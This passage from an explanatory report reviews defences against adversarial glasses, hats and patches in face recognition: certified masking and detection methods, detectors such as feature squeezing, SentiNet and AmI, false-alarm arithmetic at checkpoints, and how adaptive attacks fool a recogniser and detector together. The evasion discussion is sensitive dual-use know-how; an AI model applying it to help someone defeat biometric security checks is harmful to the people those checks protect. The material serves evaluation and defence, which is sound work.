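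### Certified detection

Certified detection needs a weaker proof because the system only has to raise an alarm, not recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which needs one round of masks. The system raises an alarm if any masked version of the image gets a different answer from the unmasked one.

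An image is certified if the system gives the right answer with each mask applied on its own. If an attacker then adds a patch that produces a wrong answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the right one. The two answers differ, so the system raises an alarm. With 36 masks, certification takes 36 masked images rather than 666.

The weaker guarantee covers more images. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, the method certified 69.3% of images, with a network whose clean accuracy was 82.5%. But it raised false alarms on 16.0% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, because hiding part of an ordinary picture can change the answer. At an entrance with 1,000 honest visitors, the same rate would send 160 to staff. Someone who only wants to cause disruption can also set off alarms.

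In the same study, Zhou and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. For almost all the images that lacked a certificate because their masked versions did not agree on the right answer, the attack found a harmful version that raised no alarm.

Their own method, HiCert, certifies many of these images by also checking the network's confidence. It raises an alarm if a masked version gets a different answer from the unmasked image, or gets the same answer with confidence below a threshold τ. HiCert certifies an image if every wrong answer on a masked version has confidence below τ.

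The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch, because the attacker cannot influence the image once that mask is applied. If this masked image gets the right answer, it contradicts the attacker's wrong answer and triggers the alarm. If it gets a wrong answer, its confidence is below τ. The alarm is then triggered either because that answer differs from the attacker's or, if the two match, because the confidence is low.

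The threshold buys certificates with false alarms, as the ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches show.

| Method | Certified accuracy | False alarm rate on correctly classified images | Accuracy when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked answers only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

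At τ = 0.8, almost every image that the network classifies correctly has a certificate, but nearly half of these images set off an alarm even without an attack. A detector that always raised an alarm would certify every image and be useless. Certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the false alarm rate, and it isn't comparable with certified accuracy for systems that must recover the right answer.

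Zhou and colleagues argue that extra alarms are acceptable where safety comes first. They also suggest taking several pictures of the same object before deciding, since HiCert often gives different results for similar images. At a gate, this could spare some honest visitors a manual check. But if one picture without an alarm is enough to open the gate, an attacker also gets several chances, so the operator would have to test the rule that combines the pictures.

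HiCert takes about 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks, and Zhou and colleagues report that using fewer, larger masks can cut this to 0.02 seconds without losing much performance. The simpler method takes about as long because it classifies the same masked images, so either could check people as they walk through a gate.

### How well the proofs fit glasses, hats and masks

None of these results comes from tests on faces. Levine and Feizi used images of digits and objects, Lyu and colleagues used objects, and the two papers by Zhou and colleagues used objects and traffic signs. The HiCert paper mentions a checkpoint with face recognition, but only to explain why an alarm would be useful. The proofs apply to any image, so their usefulness for face recognition depends on how many face images would meet their conditions.

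Size is the most obvious obstacle. Most of the ImageNet results are for patches covering 1 to 3% of the image, while the glasses in the 2016 study by Sharif and colleagues covered about 6.5%. Their shape adds to the problem, because a frame is thin but wide and a rectangular mask has to hide everything from one hinge to the other. The 150 × 60 pixel box from the voting example fills 18% of the image, although the frame itself covers far less.

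The masks have to be larger still. In a grid of six masks across and six down, each mask must be at least 64 pixels square, or 8% of the picture, to guarantee hiding a 32-pixel square anywhere in the image. To guarantee hiding the glasses, each mask must be at least 162 pixels wide and 87 high, or 28% of the picture. Two such masks can cover more than half the picture, and PatchCleanser's condition requires the recogniser to name the right person under every pair. A defender could use masks that fit the box exactly, but would then need 12,375 of them to cover every position, which form more than 76 million pairs.

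This mismatch might explain why PatchCleanser identified only 5% of faces under a glasses-shaped attack in the RADAP tests. If none of PatchCleanser's masks hides the whole frame, the proof does not apply, and the part of the pattern left visible can still mislead the recogniser. PatchCleanser would need even larger masks to hide a patterned face mask.

Glasses are also a problem because they cover features that a recogniser relies on. A photograph can be certified only if the recogniser still identifies the person with the eye region hidden. In the blanking tests by Liu and colleagues, hiding only the exact outline of the glasses lowered an ordinary recogniser's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Certification would probably lower it more, since the masks would hide more than the outline and the recogniser would also have to identify the person under every other mask. Training on faces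 with holes cut the 25-point loss to less than three points, so it would be a sensible first step.

That result also suggests a much simpler guarantee. Recognition software places the eyes at standard positions, so a developer could blank out a fixed region around them in every photograph, both at enrolment and at the door. Nothing printed on a pair of glasses inside that region could then affect the recogniser. The proof is short and needs only one image. However, the system could never use anyone's eyes to recognise them, and the fixed region would have to be larger than the outline in Liu and colleagues' test. Blanking out the eyes would also not protect against a patterned hat or a sticker on the cheek.

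A certificate that assumes a single patch does not hold when someone wears several accessories at once, and glasses with a hat look perfectly ordinary. Extending PatchCleanser to two patches requires the right answer under every combination of up to four masks. With a set of 36 masks, that means 66,711 different masked images, about 100 times as many as for one patch. The larger hidden area is an even greater difficulty. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting system in their comparison could certify any 224 × 224 pixel image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more. Two 48 × 48 patches cover 9% of the image, only slightly more than one pair of glasses.

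Detection is less affected by the number, shape and size of patches. When Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert against two patches and against rectangles of any shape, certified accuracy changed by less than two percentage points and false alarms rose modestly. As patches grew from 16 to 112 pixels wide on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, HiCert kept 62.7% of its original certified accuracy with one type of network, while the simpler method kept 50.5%. A 112-pixel square covers a quarter of the image, so some guarantees can hold for a patch the size of a large accessory. How many false alarms this would cause on faces is unknown.

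### From fixed classes to stored embeddings

All the experiments use classifiers with a fixed list of answers, while most modern recognisers compare embeddings. The masking proofs carry over fairly easily, because they require only a definite answer for each image. In verification, that answer is either match or no match. The software can compute an embedding for each masked image, compare it with the stored one and apply the threshold. The way it masks the visitor's image doesn't have to change with the number of people enrolled.

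With only two answers, the operator can also choose which error to guard against. A door might open only if all 36 masked versions of the visitor's photograph match Anna. If an impersonator wears one adversarial accessory of the allowed size, at least one version hides it completely, so he gets in only if his own partly hidden face resembles hers closely enough in that version. This guarantee requires no earlier photograph of him, which matters because certified accuracy is an average over test photographs, and those are unlikely to include his face.

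In the invented example from the beginning, Boris scored 0.55 against Anna with the glasses and 0.12 without them. With a threshold of 0.45, the version that hides the glasses would keep him out unless hiding part of his face raised his score by more than 0.33. Anna scored 0.74 in good light, so she could lose some similarity under the masks and still be accepted. In poor light she scored 0.48, and a single mask that lowered her score by 0.03 or more would lock her out. The rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, especially for people in poor light.

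A watchlist needs the opposite rule, because its operator worries about dodging. The system could report a match if any masked version matches someone on the list. It would then find a wanted person in adversarial glasses whenever her face is recognisable under the mask that covers the glasses. But the system would also have 36 chances to falsely match each innocent passer-by, so false matches could be up to 36 times as common as with a single masked image. That increase would be unworkable for a list that already flags one innocent person in ten. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but it would also make the masked faces of wanted people harder to recognise. Both rules follow from the geometry of the masks, but their error rates on real faces would have to be measured before anyone relied on them.

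Voting transfers less well to face recognition. The system would have to make a usable comparison from each horizontal strip, 19 pixels high, and the right answer would have to win by a wide margin even though most strips contain neither the eyes nor the mouth.

The proofs also assume that the accessory changes only the pixels inside the patch. But if a pair of glasses causes the alignment software to misplace the face, the whole face shifts, and every pixel may change. A shadow cast by a hat also changes pixels outside the patch, though fewer of them. In either case, the attacked image falls outside A(x), and the certificate no longer applies. To guarantee the recogniser's decision in practice, a developer would also have to prove that the alignment is stable, or fix the position of the face in a way that the accessory can't influence.

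## How do detectors of adversarial accessories work, and how often are they wrong?

The certified detectors of Zhou and colleagues raise an alarm when covering part of a picture changes the recogniser's answer. Most other adversarial detectors come with no proof that they will catch an attack. They rely on signs that attacks tend to leave, such as unusual activity inside the recogniser, an answer that changes when software simplifies the picture, or a region that produces the same answer when pasted into other pictures.

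An operator can usually add such a detector without retraining the recogniser. But many of the best-known detectors date from 2017 and 2018 and were designed for faint noise across the whole image, so their detection rates are a poor guide to how well they detect adversarial glasses.

### Reading the recogniser's internal activity

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to one layer of an image classifier. This detector takes that layer's activations as input and estimates the probability that the image contains an attack.

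The researchers first trained the classifier as usual, then computed an attacked version of every training image. They froze the classifier's weights, so its answers stayed the same, and trained the detector to tell normal images from attacked ones. For most attacks, the detector worked best when it took its input from a middle layer of the classifier, where the network has already extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the picture's full spatial detail.

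On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, although people could not see the changes. The test used equal numbers of normal and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy alone is not enough to work out how many honest people a detector would stop, because 90% accuracy on such a test could mean 10% false alarms and 10% missed attacks, or 1% false alarms and 19% missed attacks.

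This kind of detector learns from examples of attacks, and its accuracy depends on which attacks it is trained on. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the simplest attack was only 61% accurate against a stronger one, while a detector trained on the stronger attack was 84% accurate against the simplest.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, found a similar gap when it retested the design. The detector caught simple attacks 99% of the time. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of normal images. Metzen and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows about the detector can fool both it and the classifier at once. They did not test the design on faces.

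### Comparing the answer with a simplified picture

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a detector that doesn't need examples of attacks. They argue that images can vary in far more ways than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more opportunities to fool it. Their software simplifies the picture and checks whether the classifier's answer stays roughly the same. To simplify the picture, it can reduce the number of colour levels, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or average similar small areas.

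The software adds up the differences between the probabilities for the two versions:

score = Σᵢ |g(x)ᵢ − g(s(x))ᵢ|

g(x)ᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to the i-th name for the image x, and s(x) is the simplified image. The score is 0 when the probabilities are identical for both images and 2 when the classifier gives a probability of 1 to a different name for each image. If the software applies several simplifications, it uses the highest score.

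Suppose that a recogniser knows three people and that Boris wears glasses designed to make him pass for Anna. The numbers are invented.

| Name | Original picture | Simplified picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Boris | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Clara | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The score is 1.40. Xu and colleagues set their threshold so that at most 5% of the normal images in a training sample exceeded it. On ImageNet, the threshold was 1.21, so the detector would flag Boris.

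Xu and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet images that they had not used to set its threshold. The false alarm rate was 8.3%, and the detector caught 86% of successful attacks. It caught at least 98% of the attacks that changed a few pixels strongly, because the median filter removes isolated specks. But it caught only 43% of the simplest attacks that changed the whole image. The researchers suspect this is because those attacks made larger changes.

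Adversarial glasses make large changes to a connected area, so a filter that compares only neighbouring pixels leaves much of the pattern in place. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested feature squeezing on faces with adversarial glasses in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, which promotes a rival detector. Feature squeezing caught 73% in one version of the attack and 58% in another, but flagged 23% of normal faces. The researchers suspect that simplifying the image also destroys details the recogniser needs to identify honest people.

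### Transplanting the suspicious region

A patch designed to work on many pictures should still work when someone copies it into another picture. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use this property to detect it:

1. The software computes a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the classifier's answer. It keeps the areas above 15% of the map's maximum.
2. It looks for other plausible answers by classifying separate segments of the picture. It then subtracts the areas that support those answers, so that less of the harmless content remains.
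3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 ordinary test images and counts how many now get the same answer as the suspect picture.
4. It fills the region with random noise, pastes it onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence.
5. It compares both results with those from normal pictures and raises an alarm if the combination is unusual.

The fourth step is needed because a large object can change the classifier's answer just by hiding what is underneath. Noise of the same shape would then lower its confidence too. An adversarial patch changes many answers, while noise in its place does little harm.

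SentiNet's false alarm rate varied between tests. For patches covering about a quarter of an ImageNet picture, it caught 98.5% of successful attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. In a video of a banana next to a printed patch, it caught the patch in 93.7% of frames and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the frames without a patch.

SentiNet had its lowest error rate on a face recogniser that someone had altered to name a particular actor whenever a small square appeared in the picture. It caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 normal faces. However, the square was in the bottom corner and didn't cover the face. Glasses cover the eyes, so replacing them with noise would probably lower the recogniser's confidence, as blanking out the eye region did in tests by Liu and colleagues. SentiNet might then mistake adversarial glasses for a harmless object that hides part of the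 face.

SentiNet may also miss glasses designed to dodge recognition, because its third step counts how often the transplanted region produces the same answer. Such glasses may make each face match a different stranger, or nobody at all. Even an impersonation pattern may work only on the wearer for whom the attacker computed it, in which case transplanting it would reveal little. SentiNet also took about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, which is too slow for a busy camera.

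### AmI, a detector built for faces

Tao and colleagues designed their detector, AmI, specifically for face recognition. They assume that a recogniser identifies an honest person mainly by features that people can also see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through other parts of the network. AmI compares the recogniser's answer with that of a copy altered to give more influence to the units tied to facial features. Units are the small calculations that make up each layer of the network.

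To find the units tied to the nose, the software replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and records which units change more than the median for their layer. It then copies the original nose onto other faces and records which units change no more than the median. It keeps only the units that meet both conditions, and Tao and colleagues call these units witnesses. A unit that responds to skin colour might react to a new nose, but it would probably also react to a new face around the old nose, so the second condition would exclude it.

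The developers repeat this for each eye and the mouth, using ten photographs in which people have labelled the features. The layers contain between 64 and 4,096 units, but no layer has more than 19 witnesses for any one feature.

AmI then changes the activations in the copy without any further training. If v is the original activation, the new one is

for a witness: v′ = v · [ε + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))]

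for any other unit with v above μ: v′ = v · e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ))

Here μ, σ and min are the mean, standard deviation and minimum of the witnesses' activations in that layer. The published settings are α = 100, β = 60 and ε = 1.15. A witness 10σ above the minimum grows by about 30%, and a non-witness unit 10σ above the mean shrinks by about 10%. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. AmI also trims the edges of some non-witness units' activation maps and stretches what remains of each back to full size.

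AmI raises an alarm if the original network and the copy output different names. It can therefore catch an attack even when both names are wrong, but it misses the attack when both networks output the same wrong name.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, a recogniser with a fixed list of names, using 100 attacked images for each version of each attack. The table compares AmI with variants that leave out part of the method. The first version of the glasses attack always targeted the first person on the list, and the other targeted the person listed after the wearer.

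| Detector | Glasses caught, first person | Glasses caught, next person | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | 85% | 85% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses chosen by replacing features only | 97% | 97% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses chosen by keeping features only | 69% | 75% | 30.61% |
| Weakening other units only | 71% | 76% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening witnesses only | 16% | 19% | 2.33% |
| Feature squeezing | 73% | 58% | 23.32% |

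The variant with the fewest false alarms missed more than four in five attacks, while the variant that caught the most attacks wrongly flagged a fifth of honest people. On CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs, AmI's false alarm rate was 8.97%, close to the rate of about one in ten on the first dataset.

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, consider the 85% and 9.91% figures far from good enough for real use. They propose a detector that examines randomly sized pieces of the picture instead. AmI's detection rate also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, because it was tested on only 100 images per version. Tao and colleagues had to recreate the glasses attack themselves, and they did not test it with anyone wearing printed glasses in front of a camera.

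Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) had trouble reproducing the result in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. Running the released code with the published β of 60, they detected only 36% and 44% of the glasses in two versions of the attack. They reached 85% after changing β to 19 for one version and 16.5 for the other. An operator can't tune a detector this way because they don't know in advance which attack will be used. The results also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

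In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) tested AmI against small changes to the whole image that were not designed to evade it. AmI's detection rate fell to 0%, below its false alarm rate. Ma and colleagues reproduced this result with the published setting, but report that AmI caught all of these attacks with β set to 5. They give no false alarm rate for that setting. Strengthening the witnesses further makes the copy less like the original, so the two would probably also disagree about more honest people.

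Carlini did not test glasses, so his result doesn't directly contradict the 85% figure. But together with the failed reproduction, it makes 85% look more like a favourable case than a typical one. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) returns to AmI's idea of checking whether an answer depends on recognisable facial features.

### Whom the false alarms affect

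An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between people. If a quarter of travellers wear glasses, and a detector wrongly flags 30% of them but only 3.2% of everyone else, its overall false alarm rate is 9.9%, almost the same as AmI's. Yet about three quarters of the false alarms would affect people who wear glasses, and they would face the higher rate on every trip.

Tao and colleagues report that AmI still caught attacks on images of people with glasses or beards, but they don't give separate false alarm rates for people with ordinary glasses, make-up or head coverings. These rates may well differ, because thick frames hide part of the eyes, which provide many of AmI's witnesses, and heavy make-up changes features that AmI treats as reliable. An operator should therefore measure false alarms for each of these groups before using a detector.

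### Ten attackers among 100,000 travellers

If 10 of 100,000 travellers wore adversarial glasses, a detector that performed as AmI did in its original test would catch 85% of them, or 8 or 9 people. It would also flag 9.91% of the 99,990 honest travellers, or about 9,900 people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be attackers.

In general, if p is the share of people who are attackers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

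share of alarms that are real = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

The false alarm rate matters so much because it applies to almost everyone who passes the camera. Raising the detection rate from 85% to 100% would add only one or two real alarms, and the 9,900 false ones would remain. In the next table, detection stays at 85% and only the false alarm rate changes.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
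|---|---|---|
| 9.91% | 9,909 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 89% |

If each alarm takes an officer two minutes to resolve, the top row corresponds to about 330 hours of work per 100,000 travellers. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce this to under four hours. About one alarm in twelve would then be real, which a staffed checkpoint could probably manage. A system that responds to every alarm with a serious measure, such as calling the police, needs a much lower rate. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag at most about 1 honest person in 12,000.

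The false alarm rate a detector needs depends on how common attacks are. If 1 in 100 applications to an online bank involved an adversarial accessory, about 8% of AmI's alarms would be real even at its original false alarm rate. If only 1 in 100,000 travellers were an attacker, all the shares in the table would be lower, and the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold to compensate.

Xu and colleagues also warn that a highly accurate detector is useless for many security tasks if it raises many false alarms, since most inputs are harmless. Their target false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 5,000 false alarms in the example.

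Low rates are also hard to demonstrate. SentiNet raised one false alarm among 400 faces, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1 in 12,000 honest people, a tester would need about 36,000 independent photographs of honest people with no false alarms. Those photographs would have to come from the operator's own cameras, because poor light and awkward angles could raise the rate.

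### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the match and offer another way in, such as typing a code on a phone. At AmI's false alarm rate, someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would have to type the code about five times. Many people would find this irritating enough to switch the detector off. At an office door, the alternative, such as an access card, has to be hard to steal or borrow.

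Another option is to take a second photograph and stop people only if both set off an alarm. If the two results were independent, AmI's false alarm rate would fall from 9.91% to about 1%, and its detection rate would fall from 85% to 72%. The results won't be independent, because an honest traveller usually wears the same glasses in both photographs. The second photograph could therefore help that traveller only a little, while still giving an attacker another chance to avoid detection.

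Using many video frames may work better. Chou and colleagues report that with a majority vote over ten frames, SentiNet accepted all of the normal video and rejected the attacked one. But that test involved one object and one patch, and errors on a person with unusual glasses could persist throughout a video.

An online service can also record alarms across attempts. Xu and colleagues suggest using them to identify malicious clients before an attack succeeds, but on ImageNet their detector flagged only 25% of failed attacks, compared with 8.3% of normal images. Several alarms on one account would justify reviewing it, though a customer with striking glasses might also cause them.

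For face recognition, Metzen and colleagues suggest having a human intervene when a detector flags a possible attack. At a checkpoint, an officer can have the traveller take off the glasses and be photographed again. Only flagged travellers then have to remove their accessories. If 30,000 of the 100,000 travellers wear glasses or a hat, a general removal rule affects all 30,000 and covers all ten attackers. A detector like AmI would stop about 9,900 people and miss one or two attackers. It could avoid roughly two thirds of the removals, but the rule would then depend on a model.

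The officer also has to take each alarm seriously. Someone who handles 200 alarms a day at AmI's original rates would meet a real attacker about once every six working days and could easily start to assume that every alarm is false.

Street cameras make all of these responses harder. The operator has no access request to refuse, and a second photograph may come from a different angle or not at all. If the wearer may be dodging a watchlist, the alarm doesn't show whether she is on it. Officers would have to find and stop her to learn who she is, and at AmI's false alarm rate they would also have to stop about one in ten innocent people.

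## Why can a detector and a recogniser be fooled together?

Detection rates such as AmI's 85% were measured against attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knows about it can look for a pattern that fools the recogniser without triggering the detector. Researchers have found such patterns many times. The basic reason is that both models use the same pixels, some of which the attacker controls.

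Suppose that Boris wants to pass for Anna. His glasses have to meet two conditions:

s(x′) ≥ t and a(x′) < c

Here x′ is the photograph of Boris in the glasses, s is its similarity to Anna's stored photograph, and t is the threshold for a match. The detector gives the photograph a suspicion score a and raises an alarm at c or above. Without a detector, Boris's software searches only for colours that produce a match. A detector adds the requirement that a stay below c. This makes the search harder, but the software can still search in the same way because it can calculate both scores for any pattern it tries.

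A detection rate is an average over the attacks that the testers happened to collect, but an attacker can look for patterns that the detector misses. Suppose that 100,000 printable patterns would make Boris pass for Anna, and that the detector flags 99% of them. A thousand patterns would still fool both systems, and Boris needs only one. If 70% of attacks fool the recogniser and the detector misses 1%, multiplying the rates suggests that only 0.7% should get past both, but that assumes the attacker chose patterns without regard to the detector.

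The argument assumes that the attacker can test patterns on the detector itself, or on a copy so similar that patterns which evade the copy also evade the original. It also assumes that he has enough freedom in choosing the pattern. The frames in the 2016 study covered about 3,260 pixels with three colour values each, which gave the attacker 9,780 numbers to adjust. A cloth mask with 128 coloured cells has only 384, so having to evade the detector as well is more likely to leave him without a pattern that works.

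If no pattern meets both conditions, the attack fails however long the search runs. This can happen when the detector measures a property that a pattern needs in order to work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives this as a reason adaptive attacks had little effect on PAD, which looks for general properties of patches. Patterns that suppressed those properties also lost much of their effect on the object detector. The argument also fails if the detector uses information that the pattern can't change, such as a measurement from another sensor.

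### The 2019 test with glasses

In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues tested whether glasses could fool a recogniser and a detector at once. They used Metzen and colleagues' detector design because it had been among the most effective against faint attacks. The detector is a second network that takes the recogniser's internal activity as input. They attached it to the VGG recogniser and trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, plus an attacked version of each photograph. On 20 people not used in training, the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms (100% recall and 100% precision).

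The researchers then set their pattern generator to fool both models. They pasted the glasses digitally onto three photographs of each wearer, using 10 people for the smaller network and 20 for the larger one. Dodging again required a probability below 1% for the wearer's own name, and impersonation required more than 92% for the chosen victim's. When the detector was in use, a successful attack also had to make it rate the picture as more likely normal than attacked.

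| Recogniser | Dodging, no detector | Dodging, with detector | Impersonation, no detector | Impersonation, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 identities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 identities | 100% | 100% | 88% | 90% |

The standard errors of the last two figures are 5 and 4 percentage points, so the small rise is probably due to chance. The detector, which made no mistakes in its first test, therefore gave no measurable protection in the second.

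The perfect first score may overstate the detector's ability. The paper describes training the detector on attacked copies of each photograph but mentions no copies with harmless glasses pasted on. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise pasted frames, which would not help it tell adversarial glasses from ordinary ones.

The attack on both models was tested only digitally. The 97% dodging rate in front of a camera comes from printed glasses that only had to fool the recogniser. Printed glasses that also had to fool the detector could succeed less often, because their pattern must already work across changes in pose and light. The researchers did not retrain the detector on the new attacks. Retraining might have helped, but an attacker could then have targeted the retrained detector.

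The same paper found that the detector did have one benefit, which was that attack glasses designed to evade it looked somewhat less real to people. In an online study, 301 people in the United States each looked at 15 real and 15 attack designs and labelled each one as real or computer-generated. They judged 49% of the digital attack designs to be real when the glasses only had to fool the recogniser, and 43% when the glasses also had to evade the detector, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). They judged 61% of the real designs to be real.

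Meeting the second condition therefore left the generator less freedom to make the glasses look ordinary. Requiring the glasses to work for many people had a larger effect. Participants judged 52% of dodging glasses made for one person to be real, but only 38% of those made for many.

A six-point difference would not help a guard much. If guards judged glasses as the participants did and stopped everyone whose pair looked computer-generated, they would stop 57 in 100 attackers instead of 51, but also 39 in 100 people wearing the real designs. These figures are a rough guide at best because participants saw only flat pictures, as in the earlier survey.

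### Ten detectors retested

The result with glasses agrees with a broader test on other kinds of image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven papers. They made faint changes to the whole picture. The attacker either was unaware of the detector, had full access to it, or knew its design and training method but not its trained weights.

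Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the unaware attacker, largely because the original tests used weak attacks. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

Carlini and Wagner measured how hard a detector was to evade by how much the attacker had to change the picture. Evading the detector by Metzen and colleagues required changes about a third larger than fooling the classifier alone, but people still could not see them. Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective group. This did not surprise Carlini and Wagner, because an attack that can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

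Another detector worked on handwritten digits but failed on small colour photographs. The pixels along the border of a normal digit image are almost always black, and the detector relied on the slight changes that attacks made to them. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border alone, and the colour photographs had no such border. A detector trained on digitally pasted glasses could similarly rely on sharp pasted edges that real glasses don't have.

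The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier, repeated the classification many times and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. The first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why and designed a better attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. This attack had to change colour photographs about five times as much as an attack on the classifier alone, but the changes were still invisible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

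### What a fair test requires

The random detector would have looked fairly secure if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt. A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the tester hasn't found the right approach. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends testing every proposed defence with an adaptive attack designed after the defence is complete. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, because the old one tested a different system.

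The same paper recommends choosing the best attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack works on half of the test photographs and a second works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time. An evaluation that reports only the highest average for any single attack would put the success rate at 50% instead of 100%.

Developers' tests of their own defences are often too weak, even when they try to be thorough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tailored to each defence. A standard test suite can therefore expose a weak detector,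 but a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

Carlini and Wagner also ask developers to publish their code and to report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of normal images. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in their study because the code was not public. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a border or a bank, but reporting results at the same rate would make detectors comparable.

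The record of defences has not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. It concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, guarantees and scalability across the attacks that matter for deployed image-and-text systems.

### A proof that detection is nearly as hard as recognition

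*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect these failures to persist, although they could also mean that nobody has found the right detector yet. Tramèr proves that, for faint changes to the whole picture, there is a limit to how much easier it can be to notice that something is wrong than to name the person despite the attack.

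The proof concerns a system that either labels an image or raises an alarm. The system is robust on a photograph x up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly without raising an alarm, and if it either correctly labels or raises an alarm for every altered version within ε of x. The first requirement rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never raises an alarm. When it receives an image x̂, the classifier follows these steps:

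1. It runs the original system and returns the name if there is no alarm.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that causes no alarm, and returns the name given to that image.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

Now suppose that an attacker has changed x into x̂ by at most ε/2. Any image x′ that the search considers lies within ε/2 of x̂, so its distance from the original photograph is

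d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Every image in the search is therefore close enough to x for the original system's protection to apply, so it receives either the right name or an alarm. The search always finds at least one image that causes no alarm, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and causes none. So the classifier always returns the right name. For example, a detector that is robust up to 8 colour levels per pixel gives a classifier that is robust up to 4.

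Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two digits flip during transmission, the receiver gets an invalid message and knows that something went wrong. The receiver corrects it by picking the nearest valid message, which works only if a single digit has flipped.

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. Even for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, if each colour value can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, the number of possible images has more than 2,900 digits. The proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier much better than any researchers have built, the results deserve suspicion.

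Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One detector's reported results implied a classifier at least 75% accurate against attacks of a certain size, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing compares the answers for a picture and a simplified copy. Its results implied a classifier at least 67% accurate on ImageNet, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached 54%. According to Tramèr, such claims were inflated mainly because most of the developers had not tested adaptive attacks.

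The check can't prove that a claim is false, because unlimited computing time might make a classifier more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, since the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power. Certified results fit the theory closely. A certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 colour levels, and a certified classifier reached 39% for changes of up to 4.

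Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to changes of up to ε. Apart from speed, then, detection is easier only in that it can handle changes twice as large.

### Whether the proof applies to glasses

Tramèr's proof does not apply directly to patches. It adds two distances, which fails when distance means the size of a single patch. Suppose one small patch on the left cheek turns photograph A into B, and another on the right cheek turns B into C. A single patch that turned A into C would have to stretch across the whole face, so C may lie outside the detector's protection.

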